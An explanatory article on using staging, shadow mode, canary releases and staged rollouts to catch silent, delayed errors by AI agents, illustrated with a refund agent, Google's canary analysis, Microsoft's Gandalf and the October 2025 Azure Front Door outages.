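# Staged rollout, canary release and shadow mode for catching delayed errors by AI agents

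## What it means to hold an agent's consequences back

Staged rollout, canary release and shadow mode are ways of running a new or changed computer system while most or all of its decisions still affect nobody. Engineers who run large online services use them for ordinary software, because a faulty update released everywhere at once does damage everywhere. Developers of AI agents have begun to use them too. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, programs that read or change things outside it, such as a database or a payment service.

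Some of an agent's mistakes cause a crash or an error message. A silent error raises no alarm, so someone has to look for it. A delayed error shows signs only some time after the action that caused it. An agent that pays the wrong person can easily make an error that is both silent and delayed: the payment goes through, every program involved reports success, and the mistake is discovered weeks later. Holding consequences back is an attempt to limit or prevent damage until such mistakes have had time to show up.

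### The refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide 1,000 customer refunds a day. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either refuses or calls a payment tool that sends the money. Nobody checks the decisions individually. The shop finds the wrong refunds only about 20 days later, when its accountants reconcile the accounts by comparing refunds with returned goods.

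Say that on 1 March the agent refunds a coat that the customer never returned. The error happens when the agent decides to give the refund. The effect commits a few seconds later, when the payment leaves the shop's systems. An accountant discovers the error on 21 March, when she finds a payment with no matching return. By then the agent has decided another 20,000 refunds, and the same cause may have led to errors in many of them.

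The word "commit" comes from databases. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) took the underlying idea from contract law, where the parties can negotiate for as long as they like but are bound once they sign. Likewise, a database transaction, a group of actions that must either all happen or all not happen, ends by committing or aborting. Once it has committed, only another transaction can alter its effects. Gray put actions that nobody can undo in a separate category, "real" actions, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples of devices that perform them.

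*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's outward action as committed when it is sent to a service, a user or a network address, because the software running the agent can no longer take it back automatically. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "commit" for final settlement, so a reversible action can already have reached the outside world before its transaction commits. For the refund agent, the moment of sending matters more, because the customer has the money from then on.

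Whether holding back does any good depends on when the error shows. If it shows before the effect commits, the shop simply drops the payment. If the effect commits first, as it does with the coat, holding back can still help, provided that the error shows while the faulty agent handles only a small share of the refunds. Imagine that the shop gives a new version of the agent 1% of the work, ten refunds a day, sees nothing wrong for two days and then gives it everything. When the first bad refund surfaces on day 20, the new version has decided about 18,000 refunds. Had the shop stayed at 1% for the whole 20 days, the figure would be 200. (Whether 200 refunds are enough to reveal a rare fault is a further question, about sample size.)

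### Trying an agent with no real effects

A staging environment is a copy of the live system in which actions don't affect real users or records. The refund agent works there on invented or copied orders, and its payment tool writes to a dummy ledger. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises that the staging environment mirror the live, or production, environment.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company tries out changes to its services, says that test environments differ from production and that tests miss some of what can happen, so some defects get through. It also warns that a billing system tested with artificial traffic might pass the invented charges on to card providers, who would then charge real customers. Similarly, a refund agent with a working payment key is in production even if the shop calls the environment a test, because the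 agent can issue real refunds.

Delayed errors are a further problem because no accountant reconciles a dummy ledger. The shop can partly solve this by giving the copy refund requests from two months ago, which have already been reconciled. These will reveal some of the agent's mistakes within an afternoon, but not those that depend on something new, such as a product line or a type of fraud that first appeared last week.

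Shadow mode deals with that problem by using today's requests. Engineers run the new system on them and log its decisions without carrying them out, while human clerks or the old version of the agent continue to decide the refunds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, calls this arrangement passive, in contrast to an A/B test, which routes some users through the new system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow runs for high-risk uses of language models in clinical and research software, because developers can then judge accuracy without putting patients at risk.

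Google describes a similar technique, traffic teeing, in which engineers send each request to both the live system and the new one, then discard the new one's responses. If the two systems share stored data, the new one can still affect the live one. For example, a refund agent that marks orders as "handled" in the shop's real order database is no longer running in shadow mode, even if it never pays a refund.

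Staging and shadow mode both protect customers by preventing real effects altogether, but this leaves the shop with less evidence about whether the agent was right. When the shadow agent and the clerk disagree about a refund, the shop can see the disagreement the same day but doesn't yet know who was right. If the clerk paid and the agent would have refused, the accountants find out 20 days later, when they reconcile the payment. If the clerk refused and the agent would have paid, there is no payment to reconcile, so an error by the agent does no harm but stays undiscovered unless somebody investigates the case by hand.

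### Letting a few effects through

In a canary release, engineers first use the new version for a small share of live work for a limited time and compare the results with those of the old version, which handles the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground to warn them of poisonous gas. In the shop, the new version decides ten refunds a day and actually pays them, while the old version decides the other 990, which serve as the control group. If wrong refunds become more common in both groups, perhaps because a big sale has just ended, the new version is probably not the cause.

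*Canary Release* (2014), a short reference article, lists several ways to choose who gets the new version first: a random sample, the company's own employees, people with a certain profile, or a single region. A random sample seems safest for the refund agent, since employees may be more careful than customers about returning coats.

A shop can limit more than the canary's share of requests. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes also limiting which tools the canary may use, how many calls it may make and what data it may touch. For example, the shop could let the canary pay refunds of up to 20 euros and send larger ones to a clerk. Lonkar adds that the agent must not change itself during the canary. If it rewrote its own instructions halfway through, the resulting version would be untested. Lonkar simulated the procedure's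 statistics but did not try it on a working agent, though the argument for freezing the version hardly depends on such a trial.

A canary release exposes a few people to an agent's real effects in order to protect the rest, which may be unwise for some agents. Lonkar thinks splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but shadow mode or human approval may suit one that modifies records or triggers processes elsewhere. The refund agent is of the second kind, and a shop that runs it as a canary has to be willing to lose the money on ten bad refunds a day.

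If the canary looks healthy, the shop can move on to a staged rollout, releasing the change to growing shares of users, machines or regions, with a check before each step. The refund agent might go from 1% of requests to 10%, then to half, then to all of them. Engineers also call this a phased or incremental rollout, or progressive exposure. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions of customer-facing agents on 1–5% of traffic while the team watches metrics such as the error rate and how often the agent hands a conversation to a human.

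Bake time is how long engineers watch one stage before the rollout moves on. Microsoft recommends hours and days rather than minutes, with longer waits for later groups, so that people in different time zones and with different habits have time to use the new version. *Canary Release* gives minutes or hours as the expected length of a canary. Waits of that length suit faults that appear as soon as requests arrive, such as crashes and slow responses. They would not help with the refund agent, and they would do harm if the shop took two days without visible faults as proof that the agent was working properly.

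Google's rule for systems that work through long jobs, such as video encoding, is closer to what the shop needs. Under that rule, a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. The refund agent finishes a decision in seconds, but the shop is waiting for evidence about that decision, which takes 20 days to arrive. An absence of complaints in the meantime means little. Microsoft cautions that it can hide a problem, and a customer who has received money by mistake is unlikely to report it.

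These practices usually follow one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a sequence that starts with tests on stored cases, then moves through simulation, replay, shadow mode and a limited canary. Full release comes only after engineers have tested that they can monitor the system and return to the old one. The system is allowed more real effects only as evidence about it accumulates, which is sensible as long as each stage can produce evidence of the error in question.

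### Staging a version and staging an action

Shadow runs and canaries normally test a new version of an agent, and a version includes more than the model. Lonkar also counts the prompt (the standing instructions), the persistent memory, the tools, the logic that controls the steps and the rules that constrain them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, similarly lists permissions and approval policies among the things developers need to record about a release. If the shop changes one sentence in the refund agent's instructions, it has a new version, even though the model is the same.

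A company can also stage a single action by an agent that is already in full use. For example, the agent may decide on a refund, but the payment waits until some condition is met. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that, in one example, blocks a refund call until the agent has confirmed or withdrawn its tentative belief that the customer is eligible. *Cordon*, by Chen and colleagues, describes software that holds outward actions in an outbox, checks the task as a whole, and then releases or cancels them.

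Staging a version limits how many refunds a possibly faulty agent decides, but the ten refunds in the canary still pay out within seconds. Staging an action delays the commit of each refund, whichever version decided it. The two are easy to confuse because both involve waiting and both are called things like "staged" or "held". A shop can do both, for instance by running a canary whose payments wait overnight.

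A canary and an overnight hold also miss different errors. A canary for the new version does not protect against a mistake the old version was already making. An overnight hold covers both versions, but it catches only what someone can discover overnight, so it would miss a returned coat that never arrives. To catch that error by waiting, the shop would have to hold the payment until the coat reached the warehouse or the return deadline passed. Many shops already do this with human clerks, and customers tolerate it. Other actions cannot wait that long, and the methods for delaying or undoing them vary widely.

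The word "committed" can also cause confusion because it has two senses. Lonkar calls a version "committed" when it has passed its canary and become the permanent configuration, but a company can still replace that version. A refund that has committed, in the sense used by Gray and Chen and colleagues, is harder to reverse because the money is already in someone else's account.

### Why a rollback leaves the refunds paid

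Microsoft defines rollback as reverting to the "last-known-good" configuration, the last state in which the system was healthy before the deployment began, and notes that this isn't necessarily the version just before. With a canary, rollback can be as simple as routing users back to the old version. On 21 March the shop does this with its refund agent, and the old version decides the next refund.

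Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not reverse the refund, so the customer with the coat keeps the money. The version is a set of files and settings on the shop's computers, whereas the refund is an entry in a bank's books. Lonkar makes the same point about agents in general, noting that restoring a configuration does not reverse what the agent did in other systems. In research on agents that go wrong in the middle of a task, Ge and colleagues observe that restoring the agent's earlier state does not undo the effects of its tool calls, which a separate mechanism has to handle.

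A rollback can be incomplete even inside the shop. Microsoft warns that data changes make rollback complex, and the notes some agents keep between tasks are a difficult case. Suppose the new version wrote in its memory that coats can be refunded without being returned. The old version, back in service, may read that note and keep refunding coats without a return. Lonkar therefore says that recovery may have to include restoring a saved copy of the memory along with the old prompt.

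The shop needs compensating actions for the refunds already paid. A compensating action makes up for an earlier, committed one. In Gray's example, someone who has underpaid a person makes a further payment. Gray notes that accountants had long worked this way, never altering the books but annotating the error and adding a correcting entry. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* applies the idea to cloud software, where an operation may consist of several separate steps and a later step may fail after earlier ones have gone through.

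In the shop, compensation means charging the customer for the coat or asking for the money back. The shop first has to work out which refunds the faulty version decided, which it can do only if it recorded which version was running when. The new charge is also a committed action and can itself go wrong. The card may have expired, or the coat may turn up in the warehouse the next day. And a compensating payment does little about a customer whom the agent wrongly refused a refund in March and who now shops elsewhere.

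## Canary releases at Google: how large and how long

Charging back ten wrong refunds is much easier than charging back two hundred, so the shop wants to know how small its canary can be and how long it has to run. Google's engineers have written about both questions for ordinary software. Google traces most of its incidents to new program versions and configuration changes, and *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) reports that its reliability engineers now assume every release may contain a bug.

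### Choosing the canary and the control group

Engineers first choose which part of the service gets the new version. They want this canary to be small, so that a bad release does little harm, but also large enough and run for long enough to represent the whole service. If a service handles many kinds of requests, engineers learn little from a handful of them. A fault that appears only under heavy load also won't show up if the canary runs only when traffic is low, such as at three in the morning.

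A team's release schedule limits how long each canary can last. A team that releases daily can't run week-long canaries one at a time, and Google strongly advises against running several at once because they can contaminate each other's results. A shop that rewrites its refund agent's instructions every few days couldn't finish a 20-day canary before the next rewrite.

Google considers it risky to replace the old version everywhere and compare measurements from before and after the release, instead of keeping a control group, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. After a Monday release, engineers might be comparing a working day with a weekend. A before/after comparison may reveal a badly broken release sooner, but only because every user runs into the fault.

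### Choosing what to measure

Google's standard example is a release that fails 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, it fails 1% of all requests (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). This limits the harm to users, but engineers may be unable to tell a 1% overall error rate from the usual background. They therefore have to count errors separately for the canary and the control, which makes the fault obvious because the canary's own error rate is 20%.

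By the same arithmetic, a faulty refund agent is very hard to detect. If it handles 5% of the decisions and gets 1% of those wrong, the shop makes one extra wrong refund every two days, among 2,000 decisions. The accountants would probably not connect these errors unless each refund's record showed which version of the agent decided it.

The calculation assumes uniform load, and Google notes that it covers only failed requests, not incidents such as data leaks. A canary could leak the entire customer database while handling only a few requests.

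Google advises ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, failed requests and slow responses are better metrics than processor use, which can rise without affecting anyone. Engineers must also decide how much change in each metric is acceptable. Limits that are too strict cause so many false alarms that people start ignoring the canary, while lenient ones let bad releases pass.

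In a small early stage, Google prefers to monitor the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. A healthy version rarely crashes, so even a few crashes in a small sample suggest a problem, whereas engineers need many requests to detect slightly slower responses. For the refund agent, the equivalent signs might be failed payment calls and refunds larger than the original order. The shop could add subtler metrics once the canary is larger.

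The share of requests that the agent approves is available the same day. It would reveal an agent that had started approving nearly everything, but it could easily miss a small rise in wrong refunds. If the agent normally approves about half of all requests, chance alone would typically shift the number of approvals in 300 decisions by about nine, while a 1% rate of wrong refunds would add only three. Subtle declines in quality are hard to pin down in agent products generally. For example, regressions in the coding agent Claude Code took weeks to identify in spring 2026.

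### The Canary Analysis Service

Google has automated the comparison between canary and control. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared system, CAS, that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A separate rollout tool puts the new version on part of a service and sends CAS a request that specifies the canary, the control group and the time range. CAS fetches the measurements for both groups and runs a series of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. It returns FAIL if any check fails, NONE if it cannot reach a verdict, and PASS otherwise. The rollout tool then continues the rollout, rolls it back or alerts a human.

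CAS gives no confidence score, because each rollout tool would then need its own rule for acting on the score. It tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. The new refund agent would pass if it paid for coats that nobody returned as often as the old one does. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets as well.

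CAS needs at least five minutes of data, which is long enough to catch a crash but far too short to catch an error that takes 20 days to surface. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that relative comparisons work very badly for a metric that is usually zero, and the shop's count of wrong refunds in a small canary is usually zero. CAS also learns a service's normal behaviour from past releases, so if engineers keep retrying a failed release, it eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. In some incidents, people disregarded a failure and released a broken version.

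Davidovič and Beyer write that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups at Google that don't use it write noticeably more postmortems (reports written after an incident). The difference in postmortems is weak evidence that CAS works, since teams that adopt it may already be more careful. The developers considered measuring its effect by ignoring some of the failures it reported, but did not expect a clear answer because many other factors determine how bad an outage is.

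### Shared systems and copied traffic

The comparison works best if the canary and the control don't affect each other, but they often share databases, networks and other services. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the canary, and the response changes the user's second request, which goes to the control and alters its behaviour. In the shop, the new agent might wrongly mark a coat as returned. When the customer writes again about the delivery charge, the old agent reads the mark and refunds the charge too, so the second error counts against the old version. A canary that overloads a shared database slows down both groups, so the difference between them may stay small.

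Teeing sends copies of live requests to the new version, so its mistakes don't reach users. But Google considers it more complicated to set up than a simple canary, and unreliable for stateful systems, whose behaviour depends on earlier events. For example, if the live and new versions share a cache (a store of recently used data), the live request may load an item that the copied request then finds there, making the new version look faster than it is. Copied requests can also burden the live system. An InfoQ (2021) article on dark launches, in which companies run a new feature before announcing it, recommends watching the data store for unusually heavy reads and writes.

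Billing is particularly hard to test. Engineers may leave the payment step out of a test to avoid charging real cards, but Google points out that the step then goes untested. To move customers to a new system without their noticing, engineers also need to do more than compare its responses with the old system's. An engineer on a Google podcast says the two systems must also make compatible changes to stored data. Customers see billing data only when the invoice arrives at the end of the month, so a wrong charge could go unnoticed for weeks even though the systems' responses match.

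### How long Google waits

Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb in which a staged rollout starts with 0.1% of user traffic and grows tenfold every 24 hours, reaching everyone on the fourth day. Engineers also vary the location of the servers they upgrade. Google Cloud describes a slower process that typically takes a week. Each step includes a waiting period, or bake time, for "slow-burning issues" to appear, and new steps begin only during the responsible team's business hours.

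Google's rule that a canary should span at least one unit of work matters more for agents than for most web services. For example, an agent might negotiate with suppliers over late deliveries, with each case taking between an hour and five days. The cases finished during a one-day canary would be the quick ones, which are probably also the easy ones. An agent that handles easy cases well but gives away too much money in difficult ones would do very well in this canary.

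Google also recommends that the same group of machines, canary or control, handle every stage of a job. For the supplier agent, the version that opens a case should also close it. If the old version takes over from the new one on the third day, nobody can tell which version was responsible for the result.

Five days would still be only the minimum for the supplier agent, because a bad settlement might not be noticeable until the supplier's next invoice arrives.

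### How many refunds it takes

Even a canary that lasts long enough may contain too few decisions for an error to occur. Suppose each decision is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then the chance that one decision is right is 1 − p, the chance that n decisions are all right is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the shop to have a 95% chance of at least one error, the chance of none, (1 − p)^n, must be 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, n is about 3/p.

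Medical researchers use the same equation in reverse, to estimate how common a side effect could be if no patient in a trial has had it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the upper limit from it, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the short version, the "rule of three": after n patients without the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. So if the accountants check 300 refunds and find them all correct, that is evidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

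Suppose the new refund agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong and the shop gives it 5% of the work, or 50 decisions a day. Over six days, the agent makes 300 decisions and has about a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong. An error takes 20 days to show, so the shop has to wait about 26 days before a lack of error reports from the accountants means much. By then, the canary has made about 13 wrong refunds.

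| Share of work | Decisions a day | Days to reach 300 decisions | Days until an error has very probably surfaced | Expected wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 50 | 6 | 26 | 13 |
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 20 | about 200 |

A larger canary shortens the wait for an error to happen, but not the 20 days the accountants take. Going from 1% to 5% saves 24 days and adds eight wrong refunds, which seems worthwhile. Going from 5% to 10% saves three days and adds ten. The shop could also stop the 5% canary after six days, return all the work to the old version and wait for the accounts. It would then expect only about three wrong refunds in total, but the new version would be idle for 20 days.

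The shop might run the 5% canary for one day, see nothing wrong and give the new version all the work. The agent would have had a roughly 40% chance of making an error that day, but no error would have surfaced yet. It would then make about ten wrong refunds a day, or about 200 before the first came to light. Google's rule of thumb would hardly help. The agent would decide 1, 10 and 100 refunds in its first three days, enough for a 67% chance of an error, and the new version would take over completely on day four, 17 days before any such error could surface.

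These figures are for seeing one error, which is enough only if the old version makes practically none. If the old version is wrong 0.5% of the time, it would make an average of 1.5 errors in 300 decisions, and the worse agent would make three. The shop can't reliably tell the two apart, because an agent as good as the old one would still make three or more errors in about one canary out of five. With 1,800 decisions, which would take 36 days at 5%, the averages rise to 9 and 18. If the shop then rejected any version with 15 or more errors, it would catch the worse agent about four times in five and wrongly reject an equally good one about one time in 25. It would still have to add the 20 days to the 36.

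### When the assumptions fail

The calculation makes three assumptions that aren't quite true of a real shop: errors are independent, every error takes the same time to show, and the accountants eventually find all of them.

If errors come in clusters, 300 decisions provide less information than 300 independent ones would. In an extreme case, requests might arrive in batches of ten, perhaps each from a single fraudster, and the agent might get every request in a batch right or every one wrong. The shop then has only 30 independent trials, and its chance of seeing an error drops from 95% to 26%. Errors may also be confined to one kind of product. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If only 60 of the 300 correct refunds were for coats, the error rate for coats could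 still be as high as 5%.

Some faults also grow faster than traffic. Google calls a fault "order one" if a request runs into broken code, and "order two" if one request damages data that a later request may read. An agent that writes a false note in its memory and later acts on it has an order-two fault. If both requests have to reach the new version, a canary with 1% of the traffic will show only about a ten-thousandth of the errors that a full release would. Engineers can estimate the order during a rollout as RK/C, where C is the number of error reports so far, R is the rate at which they are arriving, and K is the time traffic takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. When traffic grows tenfold a day, K is about 10.4 hours. After 20 reports, the order is about one if two more are arriving each hour, and about two if four are. This works only if reports arrive promptly, so it wouldn't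 help with refunds.

Some errors will surface before day 20, which may give the shop an early warning, but others could take months, so a clean record on day 26 is weaker evidence than the table suggests. If the accountants find only half of the wrong refunds, the shop needs 600 decisions instead of 300, and the wait at 5% rises from 26 days to 32. If they never find a certain kind of error, running the canary longer won't reveal it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harms, how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. The shop could ask the same questions about a canary that shows no errors.

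The formula also assumes that the canary is exposed to the conditions that cause the error. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, a system that checks customers' requests against policies such as usage quotas. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the new code went through the usual region-by-region rollout, but the faulty part never ran during it because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. Such a change came on 12 June. According to Google's account, which the company Ventrata reproduced on its status page, the new policy data contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control went into a crash loop in every region.

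The fault had been live for two weeks, longer than a typical Google Cloud rollout, but it had effectively no chance of causing an error during that time. More traffic or another week without the data that triggered it would not have revealed it. Google had released the program gradually, but that data went everywhere at once. Google says in its report that a feature flag, which lets engineers release new code and turn it on later, would have allowed them to catch the problem in staging. Google Cloud also keeps monitoring after a rollout is complete, and during an incident it instructs staff to roll back a recent release unless they can rule it out as the cause.

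## Microsoft Azure: late faults caught and missed

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has more than 300 rollouts a day. If a faulty update makes machines crash two days later, several newer updates may have reached them by then, and engineers could easily roll back the wrong one. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the service Microsoft built to find the responsible update and stop its rollout.

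Gandalf caught some faults that took days to appear. In October 2025, a different Microsoft safeguard missed a fault that probably appeared within minutes, causing a worldwide outage of Azure Front Door, a service many websites depend on.

### A fast watch and a slow one

Azure's engineers release an update first to a test environment called Stage, then to Canary and Pilot, and then to production, beginning with a lightly used region and a busier one. Azure groups many of its regions in pairs, and the last two steps cover half of the region pairs and then the other half.

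Before Gandalf, engineers relied heavily on watchdogs, programs that check one component for known signs of failure. A watchdog catches an obvious crash, but it can miss a memory leak that takes hours to cause problems, or an update to one component that breaks another. It can also miss a fault that crashes one machine in each cluster (a group of machines), because a single crash looks like chance within a cluster even when the same fault may be a serious problem across all of Azure.

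Gandalf collects errors, crashes and performance data from the whole cloud and analyses them in two ways. The fast analysis covers the hour before and the hour after an update reaches each machine. It runs every five minutes and takes about five minutes to reach a decision. According to Li and colleagues, most catastrophic failures in Azure appear within the first hour after an update. The slow analysis covers 30 days, runs hourly and takes about three hours. When the two disagree, it is usually because the slow analysis has found a fault that the fast one could not detect.

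Rollouts continue during Gandalf's 30-day monitoring period, so it does not hold them back as a bake time would. More than 20% of Azure's rollouts last over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, so up to 80% finish within that time. If a short rollout contains a fault that takes two days to appear, engineers can still use the slow analysis to identify which update to repair, but that update will already be on every machine.

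### Tracing a late fault to one update

Gandalf first looks for unusual errors. It strips details such as customer numbers from error messages, groups similar messages and counts the messages in each group by the hour. A count is an anomaly if it differs by more than four standard deviations from a forecast based on the past 30 days.

Next, Gandalf works out which updates could be responsible. Each fault counts as a vote for every update that reached the same machine before it, and as a veto against every update that reached the machine after it. Gandalf adds up the votes across machines in four time windows: the first hour after the update, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours, and the whole time since the update. It adds up the vetoes over 72 hours. The update's timing score is

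S_T = Σ wᵢ · log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)),

where Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i, B is the number of vetoes, and the weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The sum includes only windows in which the votes outnumber the vetoes.

Because the windows overlap, a fault in the first hour counts in all four, for a total weight of 15. A fault later on the first day has a weight of 7, one on the second or third day has 3, and any later fault has 1. Li and colleagues chose the weights from experience because they had no set of correctly attributed faults to calculate them from.

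Suppose 20 machines crash with the same error, which none had shown before. Update A reached all of them 30 hours earlier, and update B reached six of them two hours earlier. Using natural logarithms, A scores 3 × ln 21 ≈ 9.1 and B scores 7 × ln 7 ≈ 13.6. On timing alone, Gandalf would pick B, even though the other 14 machines never received it.

A second score, the spatial correlation, prevents this mistake:

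S_S = N_f / N_df.

Here N_df is the number of machines with the fault, and N_f is the number of those that had received the update in the period under study. A scores 20/20 = 1, and B scores 6/20 = 0.3. Gandalf drops any update that scores below 0.8, then attributes the fault to the remaining update with the highest timing score, which here is A.

The vetoes account for faults that began before the update. In one case, defective firmware stopped containers (the isolated environments in which software runs) from starting on more than 200 clusters, both before and after an operating system update. A monitor that checked only for faults after the update might have stopped it for no reason. In the formula, an update with 20 votes and 15 vetoes contributes log(6/16), a negative number, in each window, so it ranks below any update with a positive score.

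Gandalf also reduces an update's score as the update gets older. Otherwise, if a bad update caused connection timeouts and engineers repaired it, Gandalf might keep attributing new timeouts to the old update and overlook a new one. The score is multiplied by

b · (e^(−t) − e^(−w)) / (e^(−1) − e^(−w)) + a,

where t is the age of the update, w is 90, the longest time in days that Gandalf monitors a rollout, and a is 0.2. (The paper gives b as 1 and the range of the factor as 0.2 to 1, but that range requires b = 0.8.) If t is also in days, the factor falls to about half on the second day and is close to 0.2 by the fifth.

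These two discounts greatly reduce the weight of errors as slow as the refund agent's. A fault that appears on day 20 gets one-fifteenth of the timing weight of an immediate one, and the decay leaves a fifth of that, or one seventy-fifth in total. Gandalf could still attribute the fault to the right update, but only if almost no newer update also fit the evidence. These discounts may suit Azure, where most faults show early, but a company whose agents make mostly late errors would need very different weights.

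After Gandalf identifies the update responsible for a fault, it estimates how serious the fault is before deciding whether the rollout may continue. A classifier trained on past cases and the engineering teams' feedback makes this estimate from the number of clusters, machines and customers affected.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time. Without the decay, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell by 58.8%, and without the vetoes it fell by 8.7%. Adding the spatial score raised precision by 77%. Engineers can also use their own knowledge to give each type of error a weight between 0 and 100, such as a low weight for timeouts that usually mean nothing. In a test on rollouts from early 2019, leaving new types of error at the default weight reduced recall (the share of real faults detected) by 73.2%.

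### What Gandalf caught

The paper's main results cover January to November 2018, though it gives the length as 8 months. In that time Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in rollouts to the data plane, which here means the software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its precision was 92.4%, so if the 155 failures were its correct alarms, it raised about 13 false ones.

Gandalf's recall for the data plane was 100%, but Li and colleagues define this as no high-impact outage having come from a bad rollout. A smaller fault that slipped through, or a silent error that nobody had found, would not lower the figure. Of the data-plane rollouts that Gandalf flagged as suspicious, it stopped 99.2% before production and the rest early in production. This is evidence of how early the alarms came, but it also excludes faults that never raised an alarm.

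Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 single-region deployments to the control plane, the services that manage customers' machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Its precision was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%. Its recall, by the usual definition, was the same, but the paper reports 99.8%. That figure is close to the share of approved deployments that were sound, about 1,159 out of 1,161, which is much easier to keep high.

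Gandalf caught one fault that came from an update to Azure's network agent. (An agent here is a small helper program on each machine, not an AI agent.) The update installed new drivers and firmware for network cards, but its script skipped one hardware revision, so machines with that revision ran a new driver with old firmware. Their operating systems crashed between 24 and 72 hours after the update. The rollout was still in Canary, and Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update even though engineers were rolling out many others to the same clusters.

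People could overrule Gandalf. When it stopped an update to the service that allocates computing capacity, the responsible team said, based on past experience, that the failures were unrelated to their update. The release manager let the rollout continue from Canary to Pilot. Gandalf stopped it again there for the same reason, and this time the team investigated and found the bug. Some customers in Pilot regions ran into the bug, but engineers had already deployed a fix by the time those customers reported it.

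Microsoft has kept using Gandalf since the paper came out. In an undated post, the company describes Gandalf as the default baseline for validating releases in many Azure services and repeats that some faults don't appear for several days.

### The deleted folder

An update to another helper program accidentally deleted an important folder. Nothing failed at first because no program needed the folder. Later, a customer's operating system update touched the folder and triggered errors, which Gandalf wrongly attributed to the operating system update.

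The delay depended on when some program next needed the folder, so no bake time was sure to be long enough. The timing was also misleading, because the operating system update had triggered the errors and Gandalf gives more weight to an update that comes just before a fault. Rolling back that update might have stopped the errors, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis while the folder was still missing.

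An AI agent can easily make a silent error of this kind. Suppose a company's agent tidies a list of suppliers and deletes what looks like a duplicate entry, but that entry held a supplier's new bank details. The database reports success. A month later, the payment program finds only the old entry and tries to pay a closed account. If engineers updated the payment program that week, they will probably suspect the update. To trace the error to the agent, they would need a record of who deleted the entry and when.

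It is better for the company if the old account is closed, because the payment then fails visibly. If the account still works and belongs to someone else, the payment succeeds, so a system like Gandalf would have no error message to count and would never start to look for a cause.

### An override on 9 October 2025

Azure Front Door receives visitors' requests to websites and applications and passes them on to the customer's servers. It runs at more than 210 locations, called edge sites. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), an account of the two outages of October 2025, explains that different kinds of changes to the service spread at very different speeds. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out new versions of Front Door's own software. Daily security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, goes through several stages with a bake time of over 12 hours. Both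 outages came from customers' changes to their own settings, which used to go worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes because customers of such services expect that speed.

A protection system called ConfigShield applied even the fast changes in stages, first at a few sites and then at more, and continued only if errors and response times stayed within strict limits. At each stage it also rechecked the health of the earlier stages. Tiwari and colleagues don't mention Gandalf, so the outages are not evidence about how well Gandalf works.

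On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a bug in the control plane, which translates customers' settings into instructions for the edge sites. The bug produced faulty instructions, and ConfigShield stopped them from spreading. Two days later, engineers ran a manual cleanup to remove the faulty data, but the cleanup bypassed ConfigShield. The data reached more edge sites, where it set off a second bug and crashed servers. Boltrics' *Intermittent issues in Business Central and Scanning* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's preliminary review, adds that taking over the traffic then overloaded the remaining sites. At the peak, about 6% of requests failed in Europe and 16% or 17% in Africa, where Microsoft's accounts differ.

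The staged rollout worked on 7 October but protected no one on 9 October, because the Front Door engineers regarded the cleanup as maintenance and did not send it through the same checks. The release manager in the *Gandalf* paper knowingly overruled a warning, but his release still had to go through Pilot. A shop could make the Front Door engineers' mistake if it held suspicious refunds overnight and an employee cleared the queue with a script that called the payment tool directly.

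### Checks that ended too early on 29 October

The disruption on 29 October happened without anyone bypassing ConfigShield. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), summarizing Microsoft's findings, notes that customers had made a series of individually valid changes. But two different versions of the control plane had processed the changes, and together they produced data that the edge servers couldn't handle safely.

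The fault appeared late because of how each server switched to new settings. A master process loaded them and passed them to the worker processes that handled visitors' requests, and the server then reported success to ConfigShield. After that, the master process freed the memory used by the old settings asynchronously, meaning in the background. It counted how many things were still using each piece of data to determine what it could safely free, and a bug in the counting made it crash.

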